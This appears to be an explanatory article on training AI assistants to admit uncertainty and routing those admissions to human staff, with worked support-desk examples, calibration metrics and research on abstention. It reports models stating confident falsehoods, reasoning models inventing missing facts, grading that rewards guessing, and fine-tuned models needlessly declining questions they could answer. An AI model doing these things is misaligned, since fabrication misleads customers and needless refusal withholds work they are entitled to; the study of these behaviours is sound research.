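# Teaching an AI assistant to admit uncertainty and using the admission to call in a human

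## What does it mean for an assistant to admit uncertainty, and how can software use it?

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, that has been further trained to answer people's requests. It can reply fluently to almost any question, including questions it has no good basis for answering. An admission of uncertainty, or admission for short, is any statement in the model's output that it does not know, may be wrong, lacks something it needs, or needs a human. A customer who reads "I'm not sure" can check elsewhere, and software that detects those words can hold the reply back and pass the case to a member of staff, which is usually called escalation.

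A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances, and its support assistant receives 10,000 questions a month. Of these, 9,000 have a correct answer that the assistant is allowed to give. The other 1,000 do not, for instance because the customer forgot to name the product or wants a refund that only a manager can grant. If the assistant answers every question, it gets 8,000 right and 2,000 wrong. The wrong answers are to the 1,000 unanswerable questions and to 1,000 others that had a correct answer.

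The assistant can also guess, which means stating its best answer as if it were certain. It can hedge, using wording such as "I think" that weakens an answer without withholding it. It can abstain by admitting uncertainty instead of answering, or it can ask for a person. The company would like plain answers to the 8,000 questions and something else for the 2,000, but the questions arrive without labels showing which group they belong to.

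### Four links from the model to a person

Suppose a customer writes, "A friend gave me her coffee machine. Does the two-year guarantee still cover the pump?" The company's terms describe the guarantee but don't mention second owners.

The process starts with signs from the model itself that its answer is unreliable. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and for a yes-or-no question the probability may split between "yes" and "no". Ten runs on the same question might also give six of one answer and four of the other. Both signs can be missing when the answer is wrong. A model that learned an outdated rule, for example, may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

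If the model writes "Yes, the guarantee covers the pump", its wording hides the evidence of uncertainty from everyone who uses the answer. It could instead write "I think so", say that the terms do not mention second owners and a colleague should confirm, or write "Yes (55% confident)". The 55% is a stated confidence, the probability of being right that the model gives in its own output. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats hedging words, abstention and numeric scores as separate ways to express uncertainty, and a model may not be equally good at all of them.

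Software then has to detect the escalation signal, the part of the output that it reads to decide whether to escalate. A search for "I don't know" would miss uncertainty expressed in other words, such as a sentence about second owners. Finally, a handoff rule acts on the signal. A rule that escalates everything below 70% confidence sends this question to staff, while a rule with a 50% threshold sends the customer an answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much staff time costs.

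Losses add up along the chain. If each of the four links worked for 90% of the wrong answers that reached it, about 1,310 of the 2,000 would reach a person (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). A better detector can't help when the model wrote "yes" without expressing any doubt.

There is decent evidence that models often fail to put their internal signs of uncertainty into words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had no training on human preferences. For GPT-2 XL, an old English model, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) was 2.5 times as high on fabricated history, yet phrases such as "not sure" became no more common on unfamiliar questions. That test used only 30 English questions, and nobody had trained GPT-2 to be an assistant, so the result may be weak evidence about current products. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate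 steps before answering, are closer to those products. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they register internally whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer.

Software can misjudge whether a reply is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that classifies another model's output, to detect abstentions. The judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

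### Reasons for an admission

Admissions differ in their cause, and the cause decides whether a human can help.

- The model lacks the fact. A customer asks about a product that came out last week. Staff can answer, and so might a search of the company's documents.
- The question omits something or rests on a false premise. "Which descaler should I use?" needs the name of the machine, and "Why did you abolish free returns?" needs a correction if free returns still exist. The assistant can usually ask or correct the customer itself.
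- Nobody knows. No employee can tell a customer whether a particular pump will fail in its fourth year, so escalation only adds a wait.
- The matter needs a person's authority. A customer wants a refund after the deadline. The assistant may be quite certain what the terms say, but it has no power to make an exception. High confidence is no reason to keep this case away from staff.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the field, defines abstention as a refusal to answer and examines it from the perspectives of the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. In its formal scheme, a system scores how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values, each from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0, answers fully if all are 1, and otherwise follows a rule the designer chooses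 for combining the scores. The survey also counts partial abstention, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess. It describes abstaining as a step towards getting more information, which is how an escalation system uses it.

AbstentionBench, a test set of over 35,000 unanswerable questions, uses finer categories: unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Neither scheme has a category for missing authority. That makes sense for research on question answering, but it leaves out a large part of what support staff do.

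The human-values perspective includes refusals that are not admissions of uncertainty. A model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may know how, but its training or its operator's policy rules the answer out. Staff should not receive such a request as an unanswered question. Kirichenko and colleagues treat policy and safety refusals separately for this reason. But a model may use the same words, such as "I can't help with that", for a missing document and a forbidden topic.

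*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason the model gives: it lacks the capacity (access, tools or knowledge), it must follow a rule, or the request is wrong. Some refusals give no reason, so software that reads only the reply can't sort them this way.

The two kinds of refusal also overlap inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts and compared the internal activations of six fairly small models. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from those activations also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two kinds differed mostly in the later layers. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language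 Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) also found distinct but partly shared representations for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in two small models. An operator who suppresses excessive policy refusals might therefore lose some honest admissions as well, though results from models this small may not carry over to the largest ones.

### Coverage and risk

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and how its error rate falls as it rejects more. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed. It separates ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the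 input, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. Rejection can happen in a filter in front of the model, through a threshold on the model's confidence, or within the model itself. An assistant that learns to write "I don't know" rejects within the model, while software that escalates when the assistant states low confidence applies a threshold.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard definitions of two quantities that describe any such system. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and risk is its error rate on those cases. If the support desk escalates 2,000 of its 10,000 questions, and the assistant would have got 1,600 of those wrong, coverage is 80%. If the assistant gets 400 of the remaining 8,000 wrong, risk is 5%, compared with 20% if it answered every question. Moving the threshold changes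 both numbers, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve.

### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold needs a confidence score, and a score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

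The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

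$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the score rewards both calibration and discrimination. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the most readable definition, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one:

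$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes an equivalent calculation, which sweeps the threshold, plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, and takes the area under the curve.

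Suppose the support desk has three assistants that get the same 8,000 of 10,000 questions right and differ only in the confidence they state. Assistant A states 80% on every question. Assistant B states 95% on 8,000 questions and gets 7,600 of them right. It states 20% on the other 2,000 and gets 400 right. Assistant C divides the questions into the same two groups but states 99% on the first and 70% on the second.

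| Assistant | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk after escalating 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 20% |
| B: 95% or 20% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 | 5% |
| C: 99% or 70% | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.875 | 5% |

A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every question the same score, so its scores can't help the company choose which cases to escalate. The company can only pick 2,000 at random, which leaves the error rate among the rest at 20%. For B, a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one 76% of the time and ties with it 23% of the time. Counting ties as half, this gives an AUROC of 0.875. C has the same AUROC because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. C's calibration error comes mostly from the 2,000 questions where it writes 70% but is right 20% of the time.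 The total error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.132.

A real example comes close to assistant A. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) derived a confidence score from a model's word probabilities on 790 questions, then rescaled it to fit the observed accuracy. ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score only fell from 0.285 to 0.247, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by giving 50% confidence on every question. AUROC was about 0.60, and rescaling that keeps the order of the scores cannot raise it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC is generally low and sometimes near zero, so a good result on one is a poor guide to the other.

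Calibration still matters for setting the threshold. A company that escalates everything below 50% gets the right 2,000 cases from B and none from C. It can fix this by using past cases to choose C's threshold, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that an accurate ranking is often enough. Exact confidences would also let the company calculate an error rate without checking any answers. If 8,000 answers each have a true 95% chance of being correct, about 400 will be wrong. Chow proved a general version of this for the optimum system, but Hendrickx and colleagues warn against using Chow's rule with scores estimated from data, which are not exact.

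Benchmarks often have no confidence scores and instead compare abstentions with human labels. Abstention recall is the share of questions labelled unanswerable on which the model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions. Suppose 900 of B's 2,000 escalations concern the 1,000 unanswerable questions. Recall is then 90% and precision is 45%. The precision looks poor even though 1,600 of the 2,000 escalations stopped a wrong answer, because the labels don't reflect which questions this particular model gets wrong. The survey's formula for recall also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, which lowers B's recall from 90% to 69%. Published recall figures are comparable only if they use the same formula.

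B is also better than most real systems. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. At a support desk with a similar signal, staff would answer more than half of the questions the assistant would have got right.

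## Why do assistants answer when they should say they do not know?

Developers train an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding some replies over others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident false answers to both stages. Pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and post-training does little to reward the model for saying "I don't know" instead.

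### Errors from pretraining

The argument about pretraining compares two tasks, writing true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. For the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above some cutoff. A model that judges badly must then also write falsehoods:

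$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is its error rate at judging, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration the authors expect to be small after pretraining. Birthdays are a good example because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and no pattern lets a model work out a date missing from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

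A model could avoid all of these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text very poorly, so pretraining doesn't teach it to do that. Post-training could, yet DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know".

### Why a guess beats an admission

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about 20 points and gives about 80 wrong answers. Any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never the best choice under this grading.

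Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 20% | Expected score at 80% |
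|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3. Any penalty above a quarter of a point makes the 20% guess lose points on average. The paper recommends stating the target in the instructions so that a model can adjust its caution to match. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to pick one level of caution, and no single level is best for every penalty.

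"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but an admission of uncertainty may still score lower than a "fair" reply that contains a falsehood. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model for grading, which may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct and so reward guessing further.

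The support desk example shows how this distorts a comparison. An assistant that answers all 10,000 questions and gets 8,000 right scores 80%. If it escalates the 2,000 cases it is least certain about, it loses 400 right answers and scores 76%, but its wrong answers fall from 2,000 to 400. The second version looks worse on a leaderboard, but it would win by 7,200 points to 6,000 if the scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer.

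Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. The argument is weaker when it moves from benchmarks to training. Kalai and colleagues establish what a model should do to maximise its score, and they count the tests that score this way, but they don't establish how hard developers push their models towards those scores. Better evidence on that comes from measurements of models' abstention after each stage of training.

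### Does preference training reward confidence?

In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the assistant is trained to give more replies of the preferred kind. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that this training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Experiments support a narrower claim. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the human comparisons that developers use for this training and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models, which learn to predict those ratings and then score replies during training. The reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of the quality of the answer.

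OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a related change. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the calibration error of GPT-4's answer probabilities rose about tenfold after post-training, from 0.007 to 0.074. These figures measure the model's internal probabilities, not its wording, and post-training involved more than training on preferences.

There is also evidence that post-training can make models more willing to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and preference training both tended to make the models abstain on more of the unanswerable questions. Raters may dislike hedging but still prefer a plain "nobody knows" to an invented answer, so the effect of preference training probably depends on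 which replies they compare.

The last stage of Tülu's training lowered abstention. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Automatic checks set the score, for example by testing whether the answer to a maths problem was right. This reward is close to the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues describe, and abstention fell, as they predict. The evidence comes from one family of models, but it helps connect how benchmarks are graded to how models are trained.

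### A default that familiar names switch off

Incentives explain why a developer might end up with a model that guesses, but not how a model that has learned to decline still answers some questions it shouldn't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found part of a mechanism. They traced how groups of internal activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, influence one another as it produces a reply.

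That model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a set of "can't answer" features is active. These are patterns of activation that push the model towards saying it does not know. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model quite consistently claimed that he played chess.

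The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even though it did not know the answer. At the support desk, a question about an obscure pump on a famous coffee machine would carry the same risk, whereas the assistant might admit it does not know if asked about an unknown brand.

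This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer. But it covers only a small, old model and mostly questions about people, and the researchers reported that their tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A switch that responds to familiar names also wouldn't help when a question omits necessary information, such as a dog's weight.

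### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench covers questions like that one. Kirichenko and colleagues began with 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more from well-known maths and science tests. For the new ones, they took problems with an introduction followed by a question and added a copy of each without the introduction. A word problem about apples might then read only "How many are left?" The benchmark mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, from sources that range from search queries to medical cases and moral dilemmas. The unanswerable questions fall into six categories that can overlap, including unknown answers and unclear intent.

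The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open models from Meta and others. An LLM judge decided whether each reply abstained, and a clarifying question or a partial answer with caveats could count as abstaining. The main measure was abstention recall. Precision was generally high, so the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

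Models did reasonably well on questions whose answers nobody knows, and much worse on other kinds. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset.

Average recall hardly changed with model size across the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained more on the maths problems with missing introductions, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

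Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average when the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from (DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B). Abstention fell even on maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's budget for written reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) improved its accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on one maths set and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

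The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and in both, the extra training taught a model to solve problems that have solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward favours definite answers, which fits the Tülu result. During supervised fine-tuning, Tülu also got worse at noticing missing context, possibly because its training examples contained few incomplete questions. Neither problem seems to be a fixed limit of reasoning models.

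The researchers wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation, that described when the model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without a significant loss of precision. The researchers doubt that a prompt repairs the underlying reasoning about uncertainty, but it is still an easy first step for a company running a support desk. The improvement also suggests that some of the failure comes from the models' default behaviour rather than an inability to recognise when to abstain.

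### Frontier models in late 2026

All of those models are now old. The most useful figures for current models come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. This scoring matches the one-point penalty in the table above.

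Scores on the test have risen quickly. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In later standings from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, and then GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

Subtracting a model's published net score from its accuracy also gives a rough estimate of how often it answered wrongly. The model declined or only partly answered the questions it got neither right nor wrong.

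| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. It has come down a lot, but the share of questions these models decline has barely moved. Most of the gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 came from knowing more answers, not from admitting ignorance more often. (The rows may not use the same questions. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real gain may be larger.)

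At a rate of 57%, software that relies on Fable 5.2 declining to answer would miss more than half of the questions the model fails to answer correctly. The rate doesn't prove that the model ignores its own uncertainty. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right is worth giving, and 40% of such answers will be wrong.

Other current models are far more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it declines or only partly answers about 96% of the questions it does not get right. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, because otherwise its net score would be among the top three. A low hallucination rate alone is not much of an achievement, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier set of standings, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and it is a tiny model that presumably knows very little.

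Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a nine-point penalty per error, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 points per 100 questions (79 − 9 × 12). Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher, at about −9, even if it got only 20 of the 100 right. These scores assume the models' default behaviour, and either might decline more often if the instructions stated the penalty. Still, at least one frontier model now usually declines when it doesn't know, so guessing is at least partly the developers' choice.

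Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so it tests only what a model does when it lacks the knowledge. A model could improve on it and still be just as likely to invent a dog's weight or accept a false premise, the kinds of errors on which the older models did worst.

### What developers ask for

Developers say they want assistants to admit when they don't know. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, came out in May 2024 and ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Right-or-wrong grading reduces those five levels to two, so declining to answer scores the same as a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle when an assistant should answer, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above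 it.

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October version, which organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with the old, reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the new version tells the model to seek clarification where needed and, if a question is ambiguous, to cover the possible meanings when it can.

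The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more than rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the latest Spec has widened this contrast. But the two companies want much the same thing on uncertainty. Anthropic asks Claude to say when it is unsure or doesn't know, and to express as much confidence as it has, no more and no less. Anthropic also counts needless caveats and deliberately vague answers as failings, so adding "I may be wrong" to every reply would not meet the standard.

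## How can example answers teach a model to say it does not know?

The most direct way to change a model's default of guessing is supervised fine-tuning on better examples, which raises the probability of their target replies. For a question $x$ and a target reply of $N$ tokens, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of the target and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The formula works the same way whether the target is a fact or "I don't know", so the result depends on which reply the developers attach to which question.

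Example answers that give the correct answer to every question can teach a model to guess. If the model never learned a fact in pretraining, the example mostly teaches it to give a definite answer to such questions. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested this on long answers written by people. The researchers estimated how familiar the model was with each claim, cut the least familiar quarter and trained on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B then got about 71% of the claims in its biographies right, compared with 50% after training on the full answers. The biographies also became less informative, and the gain for a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, was only about 5 points.

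### From sampled answers to labels

Developers can keep the unfamiliar questions if they change the target replies, but first they need to know which questions are unfamiliar to this particular model. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, use a procedure called Idk-SFT, which has become a common template:

1. Take a large set of questions with reference answers. They used about 79,000 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.
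2. Have the model answer each question ten times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ.
3. Grade the answers. A program checked whether the reference answer appeared in the reply, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.
4. Compare the share of right answers with a cutoff.
5. If the share reaches the cutoff, use one of the model's own correct replies as the target. Otherwise, use a fixed sentence saying that the question is beyond its knowledge.
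6. Fine-tune the model on all the pairs.

Suppose the question is which chemical element has the symbol Sb. The model answers "antimony" seven times, "tin" twice and "selenium" once, so its score is 0.7.

| Cutoff | Label for the question | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Known | "Antimony" |
| 0.7 | Known | "Antimony" |
| 0.8 | Unknown | "I don't know" |
| 1.0 | Unknown | "I don't know" |

The model's knowledge of antimony is the same in every row. The cutoff reflects only how cautious the developers want the model to be. Cheng and colleagues used a cutoff of 1.0 in their main experiments, so the example answer was "I don't know" even for a question the model got right nine times out of ten.

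A cutoff fixed before training can't suit every operator. In one variant, the researchers combined the labels from all ten cutoffs and put a matching confidence level in the instructions before each question. An operator could then make the model more or less cautious by changing that level, without retraining it.

Grading errors also end up in the labels. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared automatic graders with one human annotator. Exact matching of the wording agreed with the annotator on 63–71% of replies, while an LLM judge agreed on 93–94%. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, 67% of the training questions had no right answer in five tries under exact matching, compared with 48% under the judge. Exact matching would therefore label another fifth of the questions as unknown, mostly because the model had worded its answers differently.

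### The first results

The idea goes back to *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). Its main version takes one answer from the model for each question. The training target is always the correct answer, with "I am sure" added if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it did not. The antimony question would probably be labelled "I am sure", because the model answers it correctly 70% of the time.

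The researchers tested three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They mainly measured average precision, which is high when a model gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones. On exam subjects left out of training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77, compared with 67 after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were uneven, and on one set of unfamiliar factual questions the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

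A second version needs no grading to sort the questions. It samples ten answers and measures how much they disagree, using the entropy

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. The antimony question scores 0.80, and ten identical answers score 0. The half of the questions with the highest scores get "I am unsure". This version did better than the first in all six comparisons on factual questions but in only two of six on exam questions. It also has an obvious blind spot. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0, so its training example ends in "I am sure".

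Idk-SFT had a clearer effect on the model's behavior. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results on 11,313 test questions, with a cutoff of 1.0. A needless "don't know" means the model declined to answer a question it had answered correctly in all ten samples.

| Model and source of the labels | Right answer | Justified "don't know" | Needless "don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
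| Llama 2 7B, its own labels | 29% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Llama 2 70B, its own labels | 58% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, labels from Mistral 7B | 18% | 51% | 28% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B, labels from Baichuan2 7B | 9% | 53% | 36% | 2% |

With its own labels, the 7B model answered about 35% of the questions and got 83% of those right. The researchers count both right answers and justified refusals as truthful. By that measure, 75% of the model's replies were truthful, compared with 67% when they simply told the untrained model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

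### Declining questions the model can answer

As the fourth column shows, training also made the 7B model decline questions it could answer. The model had known the answers to 45% of the test questions, and after training it declined about 43% of those, or 19% of all the test questions. The real loss is probably larger, because with a cutoff of 1.0, declining a question that the model gets right nine times in ten counts as a success. At a support desk, declining such a question would usually send a member of staff something the assistant could have answered.

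Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to follow training on example answers with a round of preference training. For a question the model can answer, the preferred reply is the right answer and the rejected one is "I don't know". For a question it can't answer, the preferred reply is "I don't know" and the rejected one is the model's wrong answer. Right answers rose from 29% to 39% of the test questions, while justified refusals fell from 46% to 39%. The combined share rose by about 3 points, so the main effect was that the model answered more often.

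Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, introduced in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, works on the examples themselves. The model answers each training question five times and an LLM judge grades the answers. If $k$ of the five are right, the example's loss is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{k+1}{6}$$

An example has full weight if the model always gets the fact right, and a sixth of that if it never does. Only examples the model never gets right include a "don't know" marker, placed after the correct answer. If the correct answer were antimony and the model gave it in four of five tries, the example would have a weight of 5/6 and no marker.

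In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the new method greatly reduced needless admissions. On HaluEval, R-Tuning put the marker on 50% of right answers and the new method on 11%. With the new method's labels but equal weights, the rate was 22%, so most of the improvement seems to come from requiring five failures instead of one, rather than from the weighting.

An escalation system needs to catch wrong answers as well as avoid needless admissions. The published accuracy and precision figures imply what share of wrong answers got the marker. Combined with the rate of needless admissions, that share gives the AUROC of the marker as a yes-or-no signal.

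| Test set | Method | Marker on right answers | Marker on wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% | 0.70 |
| HaluEval (general) | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% | 0.73 |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% | 0.57 |
| MedQA (medicine) | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% | 0.65 |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% | 0.65 |
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% | 0.59 |

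The newer method generally admits uncertainty less often than R-Tuning. It separates right from wrong answers better on medical questions, slightly better on general ones and worse on science. A company that most wants to avoid wrong answers might prefer R-Tuning, although it would escalate nearly every medical question to a human.

The "don't know" examples also lowered accuracy slightly. Average accuracy over the three test sets was 38.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.2% with the weights alone and 37.0% with the weights and the marker. The paper suggests doing ordinary fine-tuning first and the weighted training second, but does not test this.

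### Leaving out the doubtful questions

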